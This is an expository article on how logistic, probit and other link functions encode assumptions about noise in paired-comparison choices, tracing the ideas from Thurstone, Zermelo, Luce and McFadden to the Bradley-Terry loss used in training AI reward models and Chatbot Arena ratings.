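# Logistic, Probit and Other Link Functions: What They Assume About Noise in Human Choices

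## How a link function turns choices into utilities

A link function is a rising curve that converts the difference in value between two options into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. By the 1920s psychologists were using such curves to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Economists fit them to consumers' choices, chess federations use one to rate players, and AI developers use one to turn people's comparisons of AI answers into scores for training. In each case the data show only which option won, so the size of the difference in value has to be inferred using the curve.

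Suppose 100 people each read two answers to the same question, and 75 of them pick answer A over answer B. The count shows that A is more popular, but it doesn't measure how much better A is. To estimate that, an analyst has to assume how often people pick the better answer for a given difference in quality. Under the logistic curve, 75% corresponds to a difference of 1.10. Under the cumulative normal curve, it corresponds to 0.67. Under a straight line that rises from 50% to 100% as the difference goes from 0 to 1, it corresponds to 0.50. All three reproduce the 75% exactly, so the count gives no reason to prefer one of them.

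A few terms will recur. The *utility* of an option is the number a model gives it to represent how much people value it; in sport the usual word is "rating", and in AI training it is "reward". The *utility gap* is one option's utility minus the other's. The *link function*, or link, is the curve that leads from the gap to the choice probability. (Statisticians usually keep the word "link" for the reverse direction, from probability to gap, and call this curve the inverse link.)

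### Utility plus noise

If A really is better than B, the usual explanation for why 25 people picked B is *choice noise*, meaning whatever makes the same comparison come out differently on different occasions or with different people. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered variation between occasions. A person who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens does not always give the same verdict, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around a most common value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead attributes the noise to differences between people. It treats each annotator, meaning a person who compares AI answers, as judging consistently but adding a personal bias to the value of each answer, so the randomness comes from who happens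 to do the judging.

Both accounts lead to the same algebra. Give option A a fixed utility u_A and a random error e_A, and do the same for B. The person picks whichever option has the larger total, so A wins when

u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B,

which rearranges to

e_B − e_A < u_A − u_B.

The right-hand side is the utility gap, a fixed number. The left-hand side is the difference between the two errors, and it varies from one choice to the next. Write F(x) for the probability that this difference falls below x; F is what statisticians call its cumulative distribution function. Then

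P(A over B) = F(u_A − u_B).

The link is therefore the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the errors, so choosing a link means making an assumption about the noise. Economists call this kind of model a random-utility model.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistical literature, adds the condition that the error difference be symmetric around zero, which holds whenever the two errors are independent and have the same distribution. Symmetry makes F(0) equal to one half, so two options of equal utility are equally likely to be chosen, and it ensures that the probabilities for A and B add up to one. The formula also implicitly assumes that the same F applies to every pair, so a hard comparison between two long essays has as much noise as an easy one between two short essays.

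### The probit and logistic formulas

Thurstone took the errors to be normal. The difference between two jointly normal errors is normal as well, which gives the *probit link*:

P(A over B) = Φ(u_A − u_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. His general law was looser than this. It allowed each item its own amount of fluctuation and allowed the two fluctuations in a judgment to be correlated, at the price of many more unknowns: by his count an experimenter needed at least five items before the equations had a solution. The formula above corresponds to his simplest version, Case V, in which every item fluctuates equally. He recommended it for "rather coarse scaling".

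Thurstone also treated normality as part of the definition of the psychological scale, not as an assumption about the mind. He regarded the scale as an artificial construct, defined by spacing the items so that their fluctuations are normally distributed. For a single pair, like the two answers above, any other distribution would define the scale equally well. He thought a larger set of items could test the definition, because a spacing that made one item's fluctuations normal would also have to make its neighbours' fluctuations normal.

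The *logistic link* is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

This formula follows when the difference between the errors has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The difference has this distribution when the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo originally published the formula in 1928 (often cited as 1929) to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength π and set the probability that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B), so a player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games in four. Taking utility to be the logarithm of strength turns this into the formula above.

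Glickman remarks in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo asserted the model without arguing for it over Thurstone's normal curve. Few people noticed Zermelo's paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived independently in 1952 at the same model, which now bears their names. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes their advice to judge differences between items by the logarithms of the strengths. Because of that advice, utilities rather than strengths appear throughout the later literature. The same model underlies the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s.

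### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point, and analysts choose one by convention. In Cattelan's running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a term abroad. With Stockholm set at zero, the probit fit puts London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561. The gap of 0.421 gives London a 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. Stockholm's zero does not mean that students were indifferent to going there. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

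The unit is equally open. Double every utility, double the errors as well, and the larger total is still the larger total. Written out in full, the model is

P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B) / s),

where s is the *noise scale*, the spread of the random part. Only the ratio of gap to noise affects the choices. The econometrics text *Static Discrete Choice Models* states both results, for location and for scale, and notes that they hold whatever distribution the errors have. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, starts from the same two facts to work out which quantities in a more general probit model an analyst can hope to estimate at all.

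In practice analysts set s to 1 and measure utility in units of noise, but they define those units differently, which makes published numbers hard to compare. Thurstone's unit in Case V was the standard deviation of a single item's fluctuation. The difference between two such items has √2 times that spread, so a 75% majority means a gap of 0.95 in his units, compared with 0.67 in the probit formula above. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the logistic gap of 1.10 equals 0.61 standard deviations of the noise, close to the probit's 0.67. Most of the disagreement between the two curves in the opening example therefore comes from their units, and the rest from their shapes.

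The missing unit matters more when we compare two groups of people. Suppose a second panel compares the same two answers and 90% pick A. Its logistic gap is 2.20, exactly twice the first panel's. The second panel may see twice as large a difference in quality, or it may see the same difference and judge with half the noise. More votes on A and B from either panel would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

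### Fitting utilities to counts

With two options, an analyst can read the utility gap directly off the curve. With three or more, the gaps implied by different pairs are rarely perfectly consistent. In an invented example with a third answer, C, people compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 80 times. Under the logistic link, the first two results imply gaps of 1.10 and 0.41, which add up to about 1.50 between A and C. But 80% corresponds to a gap of only 1.39, so no three utilities can reproduce all three counts.

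The standard remedy is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the utilities that make the observed counts most probable. These utilities maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of the number of times i beat j multiplied by the logarithm of F(u_i − u_j). When all three utilities are equal, the log-likelihood is −207.9. With C fixed at zero, its maximum is −173.6, where A is 1.43 and B is 0.37.

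A short calculation finds the peak. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, works with Zermelo's strengths and updates them one at a time by the rule

new π_i = [sum over j of w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] ÷ [sum over j of w_ji / (π_i + π_j)],

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j. Start with every strength at 1. Answer A has 155 wins and 45 losses, so its first update is 77.5 / 22.5 = 3.44. Using that value, B moves to 1.34, and then C to 0.88. By the end of the third round A is 4.19 times as strong as C and B about 1.46 times, and further rounds barely change the figures. Their logarithms are the utilities. Zermelo's own rule reaches the same answer, but Newman found it more than a hundred times slower in some cases.

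The probit link, fitted to the same counts, puts A at 0.87 and B at 0.23. The utilities look quite different from the logistic ones, while the predicted percentages hardly differ:

| Comparison | Observed | Logistic fit | Probit fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| B over C | 60% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| A over C | 80% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two models' fits are usually this similar in practice. But the logistic fit makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, a property they use to derive the model. Here A's two fitted percentages add up to 155, the number of comparisons it won. Glickman cites a related 1963 proof by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that, when every item meets every other equally often, the logistic is the only link that always ranks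 items by total wins.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite utility estimate for an item that wins every comparison, because raising its utility always makes its record more probable. The estimates are finite only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

### The same fit inside a reward model

A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to give each AI answer a single score, which developers then use to train the AI system itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a question and an answer together. For each comparison in the data they compute the loss

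−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is the logistic link, and they adjust the network to make the average loss as small as possible. This is the log-likelihood of the previous section with its sign reversed, taken one comparison at a time. A reward gap of zero costs 0.69. A gap of 1.10 in favour of the answer the annotator chose costs 0.29, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.39. If the data held all 100 verdicts on the original two answers, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.10, the figure that the logistic curve gave at the start.

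*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default for training reward models on pairwise preferences, and Lambert writes that most preference tuning relies on it. Many who use it may not think of it as a model of human error. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) observes that researchers often present the formula as a "pairwise logistic objective" without mentioning Bradley and Terry.

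Reward modelling has much less data on each item than the chess and university examples. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people vote between the answers of rival chatbots. Its 130 chatbots appeared in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. Sun and colleagues note that in a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. Since each answer has either won or lost its only comparison, a separate utility for each would have no finite estimate.

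The neural network avoids this problem by computing the reward from the text, so a verdict on one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers. Statisticians had done the same with simpler formulas since the 1970s, for example to predict the strength of a sports team that had not yet played. The network is trained with single votes on many similar pairs, rather than 100 votes on one pair. Where about three quarters of those votes favour one kind of answer, minimising the loss moves the reward gap towards 1.10. This calculation sets the noise scale to 1 for every question and every annotator.

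## The noise distributions behind the probit and logistic links

The logistic curve in the reward-model loss and the normal curve in Thurstone's Case V have different origins. Thurstone began with an account of perception and assumed that its noise was normally distributed. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce began with a rule about choice probabilities that does not involve noise, and the logistic link follows from that rule. Psychologists and economists later found an error distribution that leads to Luce's rule, and showed that one can learn little about such a distribution from comparisons of two options at a time.

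### Thurstone's discriminal processes

Thurstone called the fluctuating impression that a specimen makes on an observer the *discriminal process*, and left readers free to think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. Its most common value corresponds to the specimen's utility, and its spread, the *discriminal dispersion*, is the standard deviation σ of the error.

His general law recovers the utility gap from the observed percentage:

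u_A − u_B = x_AB · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

Here x_AB is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the percentage (0.67 for 75%), and ρ is the correlation between the two errors in the same judgment. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. Thurstone saw two reasons why the errors might be correlated. An observer in a generous mood finds more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes ρ positive. Contrast makes ρ negative, since an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for handwriting and stronger for lifted weights or shades of grey.

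Case III of the law sets the correlation to zero, Case IV adds that the dispersions are nearly equal, and Case V makes them exactly equal, so the square root becomes σ√2. Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. His *Psychophysical Analysis*, also from 1927, gives an example from handwriting of how the assumption could fail. Beautiful but unusual handwriting, or a specimen in German script, may evoke prejudices that have little to do with the quality of the writing, and so make judgments more variable.

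Thurstone also regarded the normal shape as provisional. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he reports that the normal curve had failed for certain stimuli, although most of his distributions came reasonably close to it. In the paper that set out the law, he says that a rectangular distribution leads to gross discrepancies between predicted and observed percentages, but that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". He thought that finding out by experiment which shape fitted best might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Meanwhile, he kept the normal because it agreed closely with his data.

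### Luce's Choice Axiom

Luce's *Choice Axiom* applies to sets of any size. It requires that when some options are withdrawn, the relative probabilities of the others stay the same. For a set S that is part of a larger set T,

P(i from S) = P(i from T) ÷ [sum over j in S of P(j from T)].

Suppose that 60% of people choose answer A from a set of three, and 20% choose each of B and C. If C is withdrawn, the axiom implies that A's share becomes 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

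The logistic link follows in two steps. First, give each option a strength v equal to its probability of being chosen from the full set. The axiom then becomes

P(i from S) = v_i ÷ [sum over j in S of v_j],

which for a pair is v_A / (v_A + v_B), Zermelo's formula. Second, take utility to be the logarithm of strength, u = ln v, which turns Zermelo's formula into the logistic link. Economists often derive the general formula by comparing every option with a fixed benchmark. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) makes explicit an assumption that this route needs: the log-odds of an option against the benchmark must equal a term for the option minus a term for the benchmark. Otherwise the results would depend on which benchmark the analyst picked.

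When an experiment offers only pairs, the axiom has no larger set to start from. Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes covered that case in 1965 with a separate product rule, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* recounts. The rule amounts to multiplying odds. If A beats B 75% of the time (odds of 3) and B beats C 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), then A must beat C with odds of 4.5, or 81.8% of the time. Case V instead adds the two normal gaps, 0.67 and 0.25, and predicts 82.3%. Luce's monograph included a table showing how close the two models are for pairs.

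### Gumbel errors

Luce's formula does not require errors, but errors with a Gumbel distribution would produce it. This distribution, also called the double exponential, has the cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−x)) and a longer tail on the high side than on the low side. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley and gives a short proof.

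A Gumbel error can be written as −ln Y, where Y is a random waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With v = e^u as before, option A's total is

u_A − ln Y_A = ln(v_A / Y_A),

so A has the larger total when Y_A / v_A is smaller than Y_B / v_B. Each of these ratios is again an exponential waiting time, with rate v_A or v_B. The choice therefore works like a race between two alarm clocks, in which the person picks whichever option's clock rings first. The probability that A's clock rings in a short interval dt around time t is v_A e^(−v_A t) dt, and the probability that B's clock is still silent is e^(−v_B t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

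P(A over B) = ∫ v_A e^(−v_A t) e^(−v_B t) dt = v_A / (v_A + v_B).

This is the logistic link, so the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution. Adding a third option puts a factor e^(−v_C t) inside the integral and changes the result to v_A / (v_A + v_B + v_C). Gumbel errors therefore give Luce's formula for choice sets of any size.

Thurstone is unlikely to have thought of this distribution. As Yellott points out, it was almost unknown until 1928, when R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett showed that it was one of three possible limiting distributions for the largest of many random draws.

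### From pairs to triples

Yellott wanted to know whether the Gumbel is the only error distribution that leads to Luce's formula. For choices between two options, other distributions lead to it too. One is the Gumbel's mirror image, which has its long tail on the low side. The difference between two mirrored errors is the difference between two ordinary Gumbel errors taken in the opposite order, so it is also logistic. The mathematician R. G. Laha had constructed a third solution in 1964, unrelated to either of these. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

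The normal distribution is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, each variable must be normal, and the same holds for a difference. So if the probit link were exactly right and the errors were independent, each error would have to be normal. Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, before it was proved.

Gumbel errors and mirrored Gumbel errors predict the same choices between two options but different choices among three. For example, if A has a strength of 3 and B and C each have a strength of 1, A beats either of the others 75% of the time, and B and C split evenly. When all three are available, A gets 60.0% of the choices with Gumbel errors, 64.3% with mirrored Gumbel errors, and 62.0% with normal errors if the utilities are set to match the same pairwise probabilities.

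Choices between A and B depend on the errors only through their difference, e_B − e_A. When C is added, A is chosen only if e_B − e_A and e_C − e_A are both small enough, and both contain e_A. The probability of this therefore depends on the shape of a single error's distribution, including the direction of its skew. Yellott's proof uses the Fourier transform of that distribution, which breaks it down into waves. Pair probabilities determine the size of each wave but not its phase. Choices from three options also determine the phases, up to a shift of the whole distribution, provided no wave has size zero. The Gumbel meets this condition, and Yellott concluded that with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel satisfies the Choice Axiom for three or more options.

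Other distributions can be harder to identify. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that for any number n, two error distributions of different types exist that give the same results for all sets of up to n options but different results for sets of n + 1.

Full rankings don't help here, although they seem more informative than single choices. *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) proves that if two models of this kind agree on all choices from n options, they also agree on all rankings of n options. The paper also uses the Gumbel's skew to explain an old puzzle about Luce's axiom. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, people who follow the axiom produce the order A, B, C 30.0% of the time when they rank from best to worst. When they rank from worst to best, they produce the equivalent order C, B, A 32.1% of the time. A symmetric error distribution would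 give equal figures. In a computer search, Yellott found that the discrepancy never exceeds five percentage points with three options, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

Memory researchers have used larger sets to compare the two families of models. In a typical task, a person sees several words and picks the one that appeared on an earlier list. *Signal detection theory*, like Thurstone's model, assumes that each word produces a noisy sense of familiarity and that the person picks the word with the strongest. According to *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory*, a conference abstract, Luce's rule and signal detection can make very similar predictions on any one task. But the strength estimated under Luce's rule changes with the number of words, while the signal-detection estimate stays the same.

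The example with A, B and C shows how this can happen. If the errors are really normal, a logistic fit to the pairs gives a gap of 1.10 between A and the others, and a fit to the three-way choice gives 1.18. The memory results therefore favour Thurstone's noise for this kind of task. They don't establish which noise distribution fits judgments of quality, which have no correct answer in the way a memory test does.

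### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott also looked for a reason to choose the Gumbel that does not assume Luce's Choice Axiom. Suppose a person takes one drink from a tray that holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that they would be just as likely to take coffee from a tray that holds k identical servings of each drink. Yellott called this property *invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set*. It follows from the Choice Axiom, because each drink's strength is multiplied by k and the k cancels, but it is a weaker assumption.

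In a random-utility model with independent errors, each cup on the larger tray has its own error, and the person chooses coffee if the best cup of coffee beats the best tea and the best milk. If a single error falls below x with probability F(x), the largest of k errors does so with probability F(x)^k. For the Gumbel,

[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln k))),

which is the original curve shifted upwards by ln k. The best cup of each drink gains the same amount, so the gaps and the probabilities stay the same.

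With normal errors, the largest of k draws varies less than a single draw, so offering more cups of each drink raises the better drink's share. If people choose coffee over tea 75% of the time with one cup of each, they choose coffee about 88% of the time with ten of each. If the errors are bounded, the best drink's share approaches 100% as the number of cups grows. Yellott proved that among independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors keep the shares the same for every set of drinks and every k.

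The proof assumes that each identical cup has its own independent error. But a person who finds one cup of coffee unusually appealing this morning will probably feel the same about the cup next to it. If identical cups shared a single error, ten of them together would be chosen exactly as often as one, and the invariance would hold for any error distribution, including the normal. So the tray example supports the Gumbel only if the errors of identical things are independent, which is hard to believe.

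### McFadden's conditional logit

The mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960. Daniel McFadden then turned them into a practical statistical method, which he published in 1974 after circulating it as *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In his *conditional logit* model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of measured attributes. For a journey these might be its duration and its cost:

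u_i = β₁ · time_i + β₂ · cost_i.

The probability of choosing option i is e^(u_i) divided by the sum of e^(u_j) over all available options. The analyst estimates the weights β from observed choices. McFadden assumed independent Gumbel errors. He proved, separately from Yellott and under an extra technical condition, that no other independent and identically distributed errors lead to this formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls the Gumbel distribution "Weibull", a name statisticians normally use for a different distribution.

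The conditional logit was appealing partly because it was easy to compute. Its probabilities are simple fractions, while a probit model with several options requires an integral over several dimensions. In 1976 McFadden considered a general probit impractical for more than four options. Once its weights are known, the conditional logit can also predict demand for an option that doesn't exist yet, such as a new bus service.

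### Red buses and blue buses

Predictions of this kind rely on what economists call *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. This is the Choice Axiom stated in terms of odds, and it fails when a new option closely resembles an old one.

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* presents the standard example to transport planners. A car and a red bus take the same time to reach a city centre, and half the commuters choose each. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Since the three utilities are equal, the logit model gives each vehicle a third of the commuters, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. One would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to get 25% each.

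The economist Gérard Debreu had raised this objection in 1960, using a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony. McFadden's version uses a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. He stresses that a simple probit model has the same defect. When three options have equal utilities and independent errors from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes them, so each must have a one-third chance of being chosen, whatever the distribution is. The bus example is therefore evidence against independent errors in both probit and logistic models.

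The errors of similar options are probably not independent. A commuter who dislikes sharing a vehicle with strangers values both buses less than expected from their travel times, and this dislike is part of both errors. In McFadden's example, nearly everyone who prefers the pony to the first bicycle will also prefer it to the second, because the choice depends mostly on how they feel about animals and machines.

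A *multinomial probit*, the probit model for choices among several options, can represent this directly: the errors are jointly normal, and the analyst allows some of them to be correlated. If all three vehicles have equal utility and error variance, and only the two bus errors are correlated, the car's share is

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

This equals a third when ρ is 0 and a half when ρ is 1. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, developed a practical method for estimating such a model, which also allowed people to differ in how much they cared about each attribute. They applied it to commuters choosing among three ways to travel to central Washington, D.C., and the model's predictions differed substantially from those of the conditional logit. The independence assumption therefore matters for real forecasts, though this difference doesn't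 establish which model is more accurate. Wise and Hausman thought it quite feasible to extend the method to four or five options.

The *nested logit* keeps the simple formulas by putting similar options into groups, or nests. As Bierlaire's *Nested logit* sets out, the two buses first combine into a single option called "bus", whose utility is the expected value of the better one. With Gumbel errors, having two equal buses to choose from adds ln 2 times the noise scale within the nest, the same kind of shift as with the cups of coffee. The combined option then competes with the car. Let λ be the noise scale between the buses divided by the noise scale between bus and car. The car's share is

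P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

When λ is 1, the two noise scales are equal and the model reduces to the ordinary logit, in which the car's share is one third. As λ approaches 0, commuters treat the buses as a single option and the car's share rises toward one half.

| Model of the errors | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, logit or probit | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probit, bus errors correlated at 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
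| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Probit, bus errors correlated at 0.9 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| Limit in which the buses share one error | 50.0% | 25.0% |

If the same commuters had compared the vehicles only two at a time, all these models would have predicted a 50% split for every pair. When the utilities differ, positive correlation between the errors makes the predicted split more uneven, because it reduces the spread of the difference between them. Suppose the red bus is better than the blue one by half of one error's standard deviation. With independent normal errors, 64% prefer the red bus. With a correlation of 0.9, 87% do, and an analyst who assumed independence would infer a gap about three times too large. Noise can therefore vary from question to question if the errors are more correlated for some pairs than for others.

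### What pairs reveal about the process behind a choice

With enough comparisons, pair data could in principle determine the link, apart from its noise scale. Yellott proved that two models with independent errors agree on all pairs only if the differences between their errors have the same distribution after rescaling. Given the results for A against B and B against C, different links predict different win rates for A against C. The logistic and probit predictions in the earlier example were 81.8% and 82.3%. If the errors are exponential, their difference has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and the prediction is exactly 80%. Exponential errors would therefore exactly reproduce the invented counts of 75, 60 and 80 wins, which no set of logistic utilities could match. This gives little reason to believe the errors are exponential, because with 100 comparisons per pair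 each percentage has a standard error of four to five points.

Even knowing the link function exactly would not identify the process that produced the choices. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model of animal choice in which the options' values don't fluctuate. Each option has a fixed threshold, lower for options the animal prefers, and only the animal's level of excitation varies randomly. If the level lies between the two thresholds, the animal takes the option with the lower one. If it lies above both, the animal picks at random, and if it lies below both, the animal waits until the level is drawn again. Yellott showed that this model produces exactly the same choice percentages for pairs of options as a random-utility model with exponential errors.

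The two models make different predictions when there is a third option. In Dawkins's model, the worst of three options is chosen two thirds as often as it would be against the best one alone, however good the middle option is. If C is chosen over A 20% of the time, it is chosen 13.3% of the time when B is added. In any model with independent errors, C's share falls as B improves. With Gumbel errors, it falls from 16.7% when B is only as good as C to 11.1% when B is as good as A. Yellott thought Dawkins's prediction was too strong to be true in general, and suggested that the model had fitted pair data well because it happens to coincide with a random-utility model for pairs.

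Some features of the process cannot be inferred from choices, however many options people see. If Thurstone's observer is in a generous mood and values every specimen more highly by the same amount, that amount cancels out of each comparison. The shared amount can have any distribution, so a model with independent normal errors predicts the same choices as infinitely many models whose errors are correlated and not normal. Yellott concluded that the error distribution cannot be identified from choices without assuming that the errors are independent.

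Pooled votes also can't show whether the noise lies within people or between them. McFadden notes that having one person draw a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to sampling a new person, with fixed utilities, for every choice. He found this attractive because economists could then use Thurstone's mathematics while still assuming that individuals choose consistently. When each person judges a pair only once, a 75% majority fits both accounts. To separate them, an experimenter has to ask the same person the same question more than once.

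## How each link converts choice frequencies into preference strength

With three options, two of the utility gaps determine the third, so under a given link, two of the pairwise choice frequencies also determine the third. The value of that third frequency depends on the link, mostly because the tails of the noise differ. The tails also determine how much stronger a 99% preference looks than a 75% one.

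### The composition rule

Suppose people choose A over B with probability p and B over C with probability q. Write F⁻¹ for the link run backwards, from probability to gap. Then

u_A − u_B = F⁻¹(p) and u_B − u_C = F⁻¹(q).

The gap between A and C is the sum of these two, so

P(A over C) = F(F⁻¹(p) + F⁻¹(q)).

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove this for any smooth, strictly increasing link that is symmetric around zero. They focus mainly on how unstable the result becomes when p or q is close to 0 or 1. The noise scale cancels because doubling it doubles both gaps and then halves the effect of their sum, so an analyst can test the rule without knowing the unit of utility.

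Conversely, Latta (1979) showed in *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons* that any composition rule satisfying certain basic axioms comes from some link, so assuming a link means assuming a way of combining frequencies.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Under the logistic link, we multiply the odds of 3 and 3 to get 9, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Under the probit link, we add the two z-scores to get 1.349, which corresponds to 91.1%.

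If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, three other links put A's share against C between 85.2% and 100%. The *linear link* is a straight line that reaches 100% at a gap of 1. It adds the margins above 50%, so two margins of 25 points make A certain to beat C. The *Laplace link*, which exponential errors produce, is 1 − ½e^(−gap) for positive gaps. C's share against A is twice the product of the two minority shares, 2 × 25% × 25% = 12.5%, which leaves A with 87.5%. The *Cauchy link* is ½ + arctan(gap)/π, where the noise follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Each 75% majority is a gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, which gives A 85.2%. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) traces the use of this link for paired comparisons to a 2009 paper by Abbas and Aslam.

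The table gives the predicted frequency of A over C when A beats B and B beats C equally often.

| Link | Both at 60% | Both at 75% | Both at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Probit | 69.4% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Logistic | 69.2% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Laplace | 68.0% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy | 68.3% | 85.2% | 94.9% |

Without a link, the choice frequencies would be much less constrained. A common requirement is *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. If both are 75%, A can beat C anywhere from 75% to 100% of the time. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the models based on any one link make up a relatively small part of the patterns that this requirement allows.

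A failed prediction may therefore be due to the link. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) defines the "intransitivity" of a pair as the difference, in log-odds, between its true probability and the Bradley-Terry prediction. If A beats C 85% of the time where the logistic rule predicts 90%, the intransitivity is −0.46. Under the Cauchy link, the other two results imply almost exactly 85%.

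In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked the logistic rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of chatbots with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the pair's results against those opponents. If the rule holds, plotting the direct log-odds against the implied ones gives a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for chatbots from different companies, but 1.28 for two versions of the same chatbot, 1.23 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.10 for other pairs from one company. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, while the two models' results against other chatbots implied 60.3%.

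When Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the unrelated pairs to have the same spread of gaps as the related ones, the slope for the unrelated pairs stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. The two groups therefore differ even at similar gaps, so no single link can fit both. The more likely explanation is that similar chatbots share much of their noise, as the red and blue buses do.

### How the tails set the size of a strong preference

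To compare the links as measures of preference strength, we set the gap implied by a 75% majority to 1 under each link. The next table lists the gaps that other majorities imply in this unit.

| Link | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Probit | 0.38 | 1 | 1.90 | 2.44 | 3.45 | 4.58 |
| Logistic | 0.37 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.68 | 4.18 | 6.29 |
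| Laplace | 0.32 | 1 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 5.64 | 8.97 |
| Cauchy | 0.32 | 1 | 3.08 | 6.31 | 31.82 | 318.31 |

Under the probit link, an option chosen over its alternative 99% of the time is preferred about three and a half times as strongly as one chosen 75% of the time. Under the Cauchy link, it is preferred about 32 times as strongly.

People choose the worse option when the noise in its favour exceeds the utility gap. If they choose C over A in 1% of comparisons, the noise in C's favour exceeds the gap 1% of the time. Normal noise rarely produces large errors, so a fairly small gap is enough to keep C's share at 1%. Cauchy noise produces large errors much more often, so the same share implies a much larger gap.

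The links differ in how much the preference gap must grow to halve the share of choices that go to the less preferred option. Under the Laplace link, each halving adds exactly one unit to the gap, because the tail shrinks by a constant factor. The logistic tail also shrinks exponentially, and far from the centre each halving adds about 0.63 units. Under the probit link, the steps get smaller as the share falls. Going from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.37 units, and going from 0.1% to 0.05% adds 0.30. Under the Cauchy link, each halving roughly doubles the gap. If the number of people choosing A rises from 98 to 99 out of 100, the Cauchy gap goes from 15.9 to 31.8, while the logistic gap goes from 3.5 to 4.2.

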